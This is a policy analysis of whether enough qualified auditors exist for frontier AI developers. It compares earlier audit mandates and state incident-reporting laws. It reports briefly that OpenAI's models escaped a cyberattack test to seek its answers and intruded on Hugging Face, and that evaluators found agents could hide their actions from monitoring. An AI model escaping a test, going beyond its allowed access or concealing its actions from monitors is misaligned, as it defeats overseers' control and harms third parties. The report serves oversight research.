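Certification bodies such as BSI already test customers' algorithms and datasets. Some also certify how a company manages its AI, but that certification doesn't involve looking for dangerous capabilities.

Specialist firms do the most varied work. A few organisations, including FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, try to break models' safeguards, which is close to the work a frontier audit requires. Conventional security auditors are easy to find, and some leading developers already use them. But Brundage and colleagues consider outside checks far less developed for security problems specific to AI, such as the theft of model weights.

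### Why a large market has so few frontier auditors

Most AI assurance is much easier than auditing a frontier developer. For example, an auditor with a statistics degree can compare outcomes to check whether a retailer's hiring software rejects older applicants more often than younger ones, and can use much the same method for the next retailer. Thousands of companies could buy that service, so the market can grow large without anyone in it learning how a frontier model is trained.

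A frontier audit needs a wider range of skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team has to match the development team role for role. An audit team without specialists in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some of its behaviour) can't tell whether the training rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes.

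Chiodo's rule is probably too strict for the Illinois audit, since an auditor doesn't need to be able to design a model to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised. The rule makes more sense when the auditor has to judge whether those tests were any good. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says the necessary expertise includes understanding how evaluations go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.

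Technical experts may also lack audit experience. Someone who has spent years attacking models may never have traced a decision through a company's records or written a conclusion that a court might examine. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators mostly measured what models could do and seldom verified specific claims by companies, partly because the claims were too vague. The researchers also knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

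Independence requirements rule out more people. An engineer who leaves a developer to become an auditor may still own its shares and would be checking the work of former colleagues. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Cooling-off periods would make audits more credible but would also temporarily keep some of the most skilled candidates out of the profession.

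Auditors also have to pass security checks. The evaluator Transluce, for instance, needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends to OpenAI's offices. An auditor who needs classified information, perhaps about a model's ability to attack military networks, would need government clearance, which can take months and often excludes foreign citizens.

Together, these requirements quickly shrink the pool of auditors. If, purely for illustration, a third of 300 frontier specialists also know how to audit, that leaves 100 people. If a fifth of those have a tie to the developer in question, 80 remain, and if a tenth of the 80 fail a security check, 72 remain. That is enough for two of the 30-person teams Chiodo wants.

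None of the 72 can start work until the developer gives them access. In January, Brundage and colleagues reported that evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or even basic documentation of how a company trained and released its models. Evaluators seldom had more than a few weeks for an assessment, and sometimes had only days. With so little access and time, even a large and skilled profession would have produced few real audits.

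### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators' access improved at at least two AI companies in autumn 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary widely.

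| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | OpenAI-approved staff for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to internal risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts of earlier runs |
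| Limits on publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | No results on models used only inside OpenAI; OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information |
| What it can say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

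Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and the logs are unavailable, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

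Evaluators need access to a company's employees because employees know where to look. Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that staff help evaluators find their blind spots. Von Arx also said that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

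Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot's access is not comparable to an employee's. But Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, and will give the full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. The first phase concerns misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The scope of a second assessment, which concerns OpenAI's monitoring, is still under negotiation. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered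 buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. It's hard to call Goodfire's work an independent audit, though it may well make models safer.

The blogger also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Illinois will require that check from 2028. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closer, since METR may publish its own assessments of the company's practices and incidents.

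Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that even this is enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Krell told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*), because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell notes that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. Krell sells security services and knows the work from audits of other large organisations. Six people can still examine one important question thoroughly, so the objection applies mainly to treating their findings as a verdict on the whole company.

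### The same few suppliers

The two companies' lists of evaluators overlap. METR works for both, and also with Google and Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. The names have also changed little over time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as the independent laboratories that had tested its models, alongside the US and British government institutes.

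A single contract can occupy much of an evaluator's staff. If METR and Apollo are still the size they were in January, the six people at Anthropic make up 12% to 29% of METR's staff, and the six at OpenAI make up 30% to 40% of Apollo's. Both may have grown since, but neither could take on six such contracts at once without hiring many more people.

When developers share an evaluator such as METR, it can compare them and doesn't have to relearn the work each time. But if METR's methods miss a certain kind of failure, they may miss it at every company it evaluates. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that developers also worry evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. If developers respond by demanding that a team work for only one company, the same number of auditors will cover fewer developers.

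The newspaper mainly covers a trial at OpenAI in July and August, to which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, but the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The autumn terms ease this restriction. The trial also showed that very small teams can be useful, because the two researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

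### Who pays and who opens the door

Auditors who depend on a developer for both fees and access have two reasons to soften their criticism. Evaluators have dealt with the dependence on fees partly by refusing payment. Tom's Hardware reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donations and grants from philanthropic and public bodies. Transluce accepts no payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI provides devices, office space and computing power.

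Donations make these evaluators more independent but could slow their growth. The case for requiring audits before there are enough auditors assumes that new customers bring in revenue, which auditors spend on recruitment. But a mandate gives a non-profit that doesn't charge fees more work without more money. Firms that charge fees can respond to demand much faster, but they have an incentive to please the clients who pay them.

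The consultancy Accenture is one of the qualified auditors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such work. Together they would invest an average of at least $400 million a year, several times the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

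Brundage and colleagues expect a second-level audit to cost $1 million or more. If six developers each paid $5 million a year into a common fund, the $30 million would pay for at most 30 of these audits a year. An auditor who criticised one developer would not lose income if the fund's managers chose the auditors and ignored that developer's complaints.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers, regulators or large business customers could pay for audits. A hospital, for example, may want an accurate audit before it uses a model. They don't recommend any of these payment arrangements yet, because there is little evidence on how well each one works.

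None of them solves the problem of access. METR takes no money from developers but still needs their permission to get access. A fund would have to come with a legal right of access like the one in Illinois.

In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff and to let evaluators keep full editorial control, Jefferson Public Radio reports. A developer would find it harder to punish one critical group if others could confirm its findings. But having several groups do work that one could do would use up scarce auditors faster.

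Auditors may also go easy on a company because they like the people there. Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors who go to Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise them, and the law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating auditors between companies would reduce this risk, but that requires several teams with similar skills.

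### What could enlarge the supply

AI could do some of the auditing. Software can repeat a developer's tests, compare logs with written policies and check whether a company has quietly changed a model since its last audit. Brundage and colleagues expect frontier auditing to need a lot of automation, because it has to grow much faster than financial auditing did.

By August 2026, investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The team of two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days at OpenAI. Their report said the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing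 key details.

Imperfect automation can still save time. If agents do half of an audit and people have to redo a quarter of that half, the human work falls by 37.5%, and the same staff can do 60% more audits. The saving disappears if nobody knows which quarter is wrong, because people then have to check all of the agents' work. Better models should reduce the errors, but if auditors use the developer's own model to examine the developer, their work may have the same faults they are looking for.

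Training new auditors is slow. Research for the UK government found no clear route into AI auditing, and assurance firms train their own staff because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. Courses in cybersecurity, data science and internal audit each teach part of the job. Teaching an experienced security auditor about AI, or an AI engineer about auditing, would probably be quicker than training a school-leaver. For frontier work, trainees also need practice on unreleased models, which only developers can provide.

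Auditors could also do more with the people they have by sharing evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer and, after the companies had approved what it could disclose, one public report on all of them. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If a general auditor could rely on that review, it would not need its own weapons specialists. But SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and most evaluators work under confidential contracts that vary by company, so auditors can't easily build on each other's work.

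Accreditation would help customers find competent firms. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. In September 2025, the UK's accreditation service was piloting accreditation for these bodies. These standards could turn part of the large assurance market into a recognised profession, and accounting and certification firms are well placed to meet them.

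Certifiers of AI management procedures would add less to the supply of frontier auditors, because they may be good at checking procedures but unable to test a model. A company can have tidy procedures and still release a model that helps with a cyberattack. Official approval can also become a bottleneck, as it has with the EU's notified bodies.

### A count that would settle the question

Whether there are enough auditors depends on the audit. The table below assumes that the six companies that signed the White House agreement on outside auditors all want an audit in the same year. The third row assumes a team of 30, which is large enough to cover most of a developer's specialist roles.

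| Audit | People per developer | Duration | Work for six developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Apollo's at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | 12 person-years |
| Like METR's at Anthropic, if it lasts a year | 6 | 12 months | 36 person-years |
| Hypothetical role-for-role audit | 30 | 12 months | 180 person-years |

METR and Apollo together had between 36 and 70 staff in January. They could have done the first kind of audit for all six developers. The second kind would have taken at least half of their people and possibly everyone, including office staff. The third would have required help from accounting firms, government institutes or the developers' former employees. Brundage and colleagues similarly judged that existing organisations could probably provide the lower assurance levels widely by drawing on outside talent, but couldn't immediately meet demand for the highest.

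A useful count would measure how many complete teams could begin a particular audit, such as the one Illinois requires, within, say, three months. It would exclude teams with a conflict of interest at the developer being audited, so the number could differ between developers. It would also count two firms as one team if they need the same subcontractor at the same time.

The count should also include a test of competence. A regulator could build a simulated company with ten hidden breaches of its safety framework and invite auditors to find them. If 12 teams applied and five found at least eight breaches, those five would count as qualified. If each could do two audits a year, together they could audit ten developers a year. A state with eight large developers would then have enough auditors, unless conflicts of interest ruled too many of them out.

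Nobody has published a count of qualified AI auditors. California could get close to one through its auditor registry if it also asked auditors how many staff they have available and tested what problems they can find.

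## Whether earlier audit mandates produced competent auditors

The current number of AI auditors matters less if requiring audits by law can produce more within a few years. Four mandates show how quickly that can happen: the EU's rules for medical devices, the US Defense Department's cybersecurity checks on contractors, New York City's law on hiring software and the EU's yearly audits of large online platforms. In all four, suppliers eventually offered to do the work, but whether they did it well is much harder to find out.

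Low compliance with an audit law can have three different causes. Suppose 100 companies must publish an audit and only ten do. The other 90 may have found every auditor fully booked, decided that the law's definitions don't cover them, or known that they were covered but expected nobody to check. The public sees ten audits in each case, but more auditors would help only in the first. The second calls for clearer definitions, and the third for a more active regulator.

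### Medical devices in the EU

Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, the kind of assessor the AI Act also relies on. The regulation followed a scandal over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone, whose maker had held a valid certificate. Lawmakers therefore also tightened the rules for notified bodies and required those that had worked under the old law to qualify again.

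This reduced the supply of assessors just as each assessment became more demanding. According to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), only 18 notified bodies had qualified by 2020, three years after the regulation was adopted. There were 25 in 2021, when the regulation began to apply, and 42 in 2023. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys notified bodies for the European Commission, counted 52 by February 2026. It also tracked the number of applications they had received and certificates they had issued.

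| Date | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The gap between the two columns is only a rough guide to the queue. The application count includes applications that manufacturers withdrew and requests to change existing certificates, one application can lead to several certificates, and some notified bodies changed how they count. But the gap shrank from about 18,000 in June 2025 to about 15,000 in February 2026, so the bodies seem to be catching up.

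The approved bodies issued about 60 certificates a month in the 14 months to April 2022 and about 490 a month in the year to February 2026. That is an eightfold increase, while the number of bodies only doubled. Some of the increase is due to timing, since a new body can take more than a year to finish its first assessments. Even so, the number of approved bodies was a poor measure of how much work they could do.

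The EU delayed the start of its Medical Device Regulation from 2020 to 2021 because of the pandemic. Certificates issued under the old law were then due to expire by May 2024, but by March 2023 notified bodies had issued fewer than 3,000 new certificates against almost 11,000 applications. That month the EU extended the old certificates to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

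Manufacturers got the extra time only if they applied for a new certificate by 26 May 2024, so they could not put off their preparations. Applications rose by 5,563 between February and June of that year, the largest increase between any two of the survey's counts.

Manufacturers also contributed to the delay. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* summarises results that the Commission released in August 2025. About half of the notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to certify a manufacturer's quality system, and most took at least that long if they also had to certify a product. On average, manufacturers' own work took up 58% of the time. Incomplete applications accounted for 39% of refusals, and another 26% concerned devices that the body was not designated to assess.

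By February 2026 notified bodies had refused 989 of 31,902 applications, or about 3%. It is hard to judge the quality of their work from this rate, because manufacturers may have prepared well, assessors may have let them fix problems along the way, or assessors may have been lenient. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the strict rules. Some of the dropped products may have been unsafe, but others may have sold too little to justify the cost of a certificate.

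### Defence contractors in the United States

The US Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies. Since 2016 it has required those that handle sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements. In 2019 its inspector general found that these companies did not consistently meet them. The department therefore created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check compliance, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

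The current version of CMMC has three levels. Companies with the least sensitive information assess themselves every year. Many of those that must meet the 110 requirements need a private firm to assess them every three years, and the department's own staff assess companies with the most critical information.

CMMC needed a new profession, so the department gave a non-profit, now called The Cyber AB, the job of authorising assessment firms. By December 2025 there were 92 such firms and 633 certified assessors. In August 2026 The Cyber AB (2026) counted over 110 firms and over 1,100 assessors. The number of assessors grew by about three-quarters in those eight months, when the first phase of CMMC had already begun and the second had a firm date. This is good evidence that people train for an audit market once they expect it to exist, although it took more than five years to reach that number.

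People disagree about whether there were enough assessors. In May 2026 the head of an IT company, quoted in ExecutiveGov, estimated that only about 1% of the 100,000 contractors that needed this certification had it. Three months later, the Cyber AB put the number of certified contractors at about 2,000. But *CMMC Bottleneck*, published by ISI Defense, which sells compliance advice, estimates that assessors could have done 1,496 assessments in a single month but did only 8% of that number. It attributes the gap to contractors who were not ready.

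Both could be right. At 1,496 assessments a month, assessors could examine about 54,000 companies in three years, roughly half of the 100,000 that would need a new certificate in that time. Assessors were mostly idle in 2026, but there would have been too few of them if every contractor had prepared on time. Even the monthly figure looks optimistic, because the rules require at least three assessors for each assessment. 1,100 assessors would make up about 370 teams, and each team would have to finish four assessments a month.

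The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, when the last phase was due to be in place. The government's own background checks take several months and delay new assessors. GAO found that the department had not worked out what to do if private firms could not meet demand. Officials said they could waive the requirement, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme.

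The CMMC deadlines moved repeatedly. According to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*, the Biden administration reviewed the original programme in 2021 and simplified it, and the programme then stayed largely on hold until late 2024. Self-assessments became a condition of some contracts on 10 November 2025, and outside assessments were to follow a year later. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the outside assessments. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that the department blamed high costs that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The department did not mention a shortage of assessors.

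The department asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. According to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), over half supported the pause. The pause was still in force on 18 November, when the head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing about a quote of almost $200,000 for preparation, the outside assessor and any repairs needed to pass. The Cyber AB argues that contractors spend most on meeting the security standard, which they already had to do. It has an interest in defending the assessments, but the point is plausible, because a company that had ignored the standard for years would have to pay the full cost of meeting it once it was assessed.

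Vague criteria made demand for assessors larger than necessary. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* cites a witness who said that officials label documents inconsistently, so companies may protect whole sets of files when only a few need it. The witness also said the Pentagon's reform task force had concluded that clearer labels were the best way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Clearer labels could therefore ease a shortage of assessors even if no new ones were trained.

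The suspension also shows the risk to investors of relying on a mandate. The Cyber AB warned that assessment firms would not survive another long break. But some demand remains. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78% of contractors surveyed were still working towards certification or already had it. Only 23% of the large contractors that hire others said they were relaxing their own requirements. An assessment firm, Redspin, ran the survey, and the contractors who answered it may care more about certification than most.

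Evidence on the quality of assessors is mixed. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined how The Cyber AB had approved 11 assessment firms. The Cyber AB had approved four without checking that the person in charge of quality control was certified, and had not adequately checked whether any of the 11 had both a certified assessor and a certified quality lead available. The department had no process for catching such mistakes. The inspector general found that the department could not be sure the 11 firms were qualified, but did not find that they had done bad assessments.

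Self-assessment may be worse. A person quoted in GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* says government assessors sometimes score a contractor 100 to 150 points lower than it scored itself, on a scale where the highest possible score is 110. The Cyber AB, which has to meet the same standard, admits that its own self-assessments were not rigorous enough. It explains that IT staff who report a weakness to their bosses may seem to be reporting their own failure.

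### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

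The city does not license auditors, so there is no official count of them from before or after the law took effect. But the calculation an audit requires is fairly simple, and specialist AI firms and employment consultants were soon offering it. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. They found disagreement over who counted as a legitimate auditor and heard that auditors had trouble getting data from companies, neither of which is a shortage of people to do the audits.

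The law took effect in January 2023, but the city postponed enforcement until July while it finished the rules. The final rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. An employer that uses a score as one of several equally important factors can therefore decide that it does not need an audit.

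Half a year later, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have used them in ways the rules do not cover. Outsiders cannot tell these employers from the ones that ignored the law, so the paper calls the result "null compliance".

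The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) provides better evidence of weak enforcement. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but received only two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

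An employer might therefore have skipped the audit because it thought the law did not apply or because it expected nobody to check. Neither study suggests that many employers looked for an auditor and couldn't find one. Local Law 144 gives little reason to train more auditors before passing a law, though it suggests that a law may not create much work for them. It also provides little evidence about audit quality, since employers published so few audits.

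### Large online platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the law, including assessing and reducing "systemic" risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. A firm cannot do the audit if it sold the company related services in the previous year, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

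Soder and Oueslati noted that few organisations had done such work before. But the law needed only a few auditors, because the Commission's first list, in April 2023, named 19 services, and several belonged to the same company. Large accounting firms took on most of the first audits, and Holistic AI, a small specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. The EU did not have to postpone the audits, and the platforms published the results by late 2024, about two years after the law was adopted.

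This is the fastest response in the four cases, but the law did not have to create a profession. It moved existing audit firms into a new kind of work, and they already had thousands of employees, experience in checking internal controls and often a long relationship with the technology industry.

The auditors had vaguer criteria than assessors of defence contractors, who work from a list of 110 requirements. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a platform has an archive of its advertisements, but it is much harder to judge whether a video service has done enough to reduce the risk that its recommendations harm teenagers. The law does not define what is enough, so auditors often relied on benchmarks and definitions that the platforms supplied, and a favourable audit may mean only that a company met its own standard.

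The Commission can investigate platforms and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide revenue, so enforcement does not depend on the audits alone. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading account checkmarks, an inadequate advertising archive and barriers to researchers who wanted data. A company with a lenient auditor therefore still risks a penalty from the regulator, a risk New York employers mostly did not face.

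Published audits do not show how much the auditors missed. The comparison by Stein and colleagues includes both platform audits and contractor cybersecurity but does not directly measure how effective the audits are.

### Which failure occurred where

| Mandate | Too few auditors | Vague criteria | Weak enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Yes, for several years | Not the main cause of the backlog | No; most devices need a certificate for sale |
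| Defence contractors | Likely if all contractors had prepared on time | Yes, about which information needs protection | Yes, while contractors mostly assessed themselves |
| New York hiring tools | No sign of it | Yes, about which tools the law covers | Yes |
| Large EU platforms | No; audits met their deadline | Yes, about how much risk reduction is enough | Less so; the Commission can investigate and fine |

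Weak enforcement can hide a shortage of auditors. Contractors who expected no inspection had little reason to meet the security standard, and few hired assessors, so assessors looked plentiful. If New York began to fine employers heavily, it might discover a shortage of auditors that nobody has noticed because so few employers ask for audits. A regulator should therefore be careful about judging the supply of auditors before it enforces the law.

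### How far the cases apply to frontier AI

The platform audits are the closest match in scale. Frontier developers are few and rich, and large accounting firms could probably organise enough people to examine all of them. The Illinois audit also resembles the platform audits because auditors mostly check whether a company has followed its own published framework. Judging by the platform audits, 18 months between signing and the first audit duty looks realistic for that kind of work.

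It looks much less realistic for judging whether a model is dangerous. That work is closer to certifying a medical device, because assessors need specialist knowledge beyond general audit skills. After introducing a new regulation for devices, the EU took seven years to reach about 50 approved bodies, and Team-NB expects the AI Act to cause another bottleneck. Frontier AI would not produce 30,000 applications, so the queue should be far shorter. But notified bodies commonly take 13 to 18 months per manufacturer, which would be too slow for a developer that releases several models a year.

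The contractor programme took its 110 requirements from an established security standard, which frontier AI lacks, so training companies could write courses and examinations around them. Even so, the programme still used an old version of the standard almost two years after the government published a new one. Officials told GAO that updating the training and examinations could take up to a year after the rules change. If an AI standard changes every few months, assessors could spend much of their careers learning tests that are already outdated.

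New York's problem with scope should be smaller for frontier developers, because Illinois uses computing power and revenue to decide who needs an audit, and outsiders can usually estimate both. If one of six large developers fails to publish an audit summary, journalists will notice, whereas nobody was watching thousands of employers in New York. But journalists will find it harder to detect a superficial audit than a missing one.

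### What the four views can claim

People who want to impose the mandate first can point to the platform audits and the rapid growth in CMMC assessors. Suppliers do respond to a legal duty, especially if they already have related skills, but the response took years where the skills were new. Local Law 144 also shows that a law may not create demand for audits, because employers who don't expect enforcement may never hire an auditor. Even companies that invest in good faith can lose their customers four months before the deadline, as the suspension of CMMC showed.

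The medical-device backlog supports delaying a mandate until the services exist. The EU set a deadline that its notified bodies could not meet and had to extend it, and manufacturers dropped products in the meantime. But waiting did not solve the problem for defence contractors. Their programme was largely on hold for about three years, yet in March 2026 GAO found that the department still had no plan beyond waivers for a shortage of assessors. Waiting would not have helped in New York either, because auditors were available but employers did not have to use them.

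Supporters of government certification can argue that a mandate alone does not guarantee competence. CMMC at least requires assessment firms to pass a security assessment by government staff, and some candidates have failed. But official approval slowed both programmes that relied on it. Only 18 notified bodies had qualified by 2020, and in December 2025, 28 CMMC candidates were waiting for a government assessment or final authorisation. The inspector general's findings show that a slow approval process is not always thorough.

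The strongest example for mandates with exceptions and stages is the EU's requirement that device makers apply by May 2024 in exchange for more time. It let notified bodies see future demand and stopped manufacturers from waiting until the last year. CMMC is a less encouraging example, because its phases delayed the pressure on assessors but also made the outside assessments easy to suspend, since self-assessments could continue without them. A lawmaker who wants stages to lead to a full audit should therefore avoid an early stage that could easily become permanent.

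There is little evidence about the quality of auditors to support any of the four views, because these mandates produced far better data on certificates and deadlines than on auditors' mistakes. The most useful evidence came from repeating checks that someone else had done, as the comptroller did with 32 companies in New York and government assessors do with contractors' scores. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a state could pay a second team to repeat part of every audit in the first year and publish how often the two teams disagreed.

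## Whether anyone can respond to reported AI incidents

Frontier AI laws rely on incident reports to catch problems that auditors miss. Acting on a report requires staff who understand it, and either a developer willing to stop the model or an official who can order the developer to stop it.

### Who must report what

State laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define them in almost the same words. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), as does the Illinois Act (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

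Developers must report an incident if someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, or if the developer loses control of the model, and this causes a death or injury. They must also report any catastrophe, defined as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, they must report it only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

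Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software and medical devices, to report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks its signatories to report similar harms and serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights.

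| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois Act | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise |
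| EU code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |

Illinois, California and New York all give developers only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Article 73 of the EU AI Act will have little effect before December 2027, when the Act's high-risk rules start to apply.

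California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a company that is still investigating might argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

New York and Illinois require all companies that train frontier models to report incidents, but their Acts set fines only for large developers that fail to report. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation.

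### An intrusion that may not have counted

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models escaped from a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks, apparently to look for the test's answers. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a paper for a legislative hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

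SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, which is not known to have hurt anyone or to have done anything like $1 billion of damage. The clause on deceptive models might apply, but OpenAI could argue that the models were in a test, or that they had not made a catastrophe more likely.

Supporters of tougher rules want California to lower its threshold to cover such cases, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalMatters reports that Governor Newsom's advisers agreed in November that developers should report more kinds of incident, and recommended cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

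The state definitions also leave out most thefts of model weights. If a criminal group copied a model's weights and used them to attack a hospital a month later, the theft would become reportable only once the attack had killed or injured someone. By then, the hospital would have lost a month it could have used to prepare. The EU code is better on this point because its signatories must report the theft itself within five days.

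### What the recipients can do

In a state report, the developer only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It doesn't have to attach logs or let officials inspect the model, so officials can learn that a model has caused harm but be unable to tell whether it will do so again.

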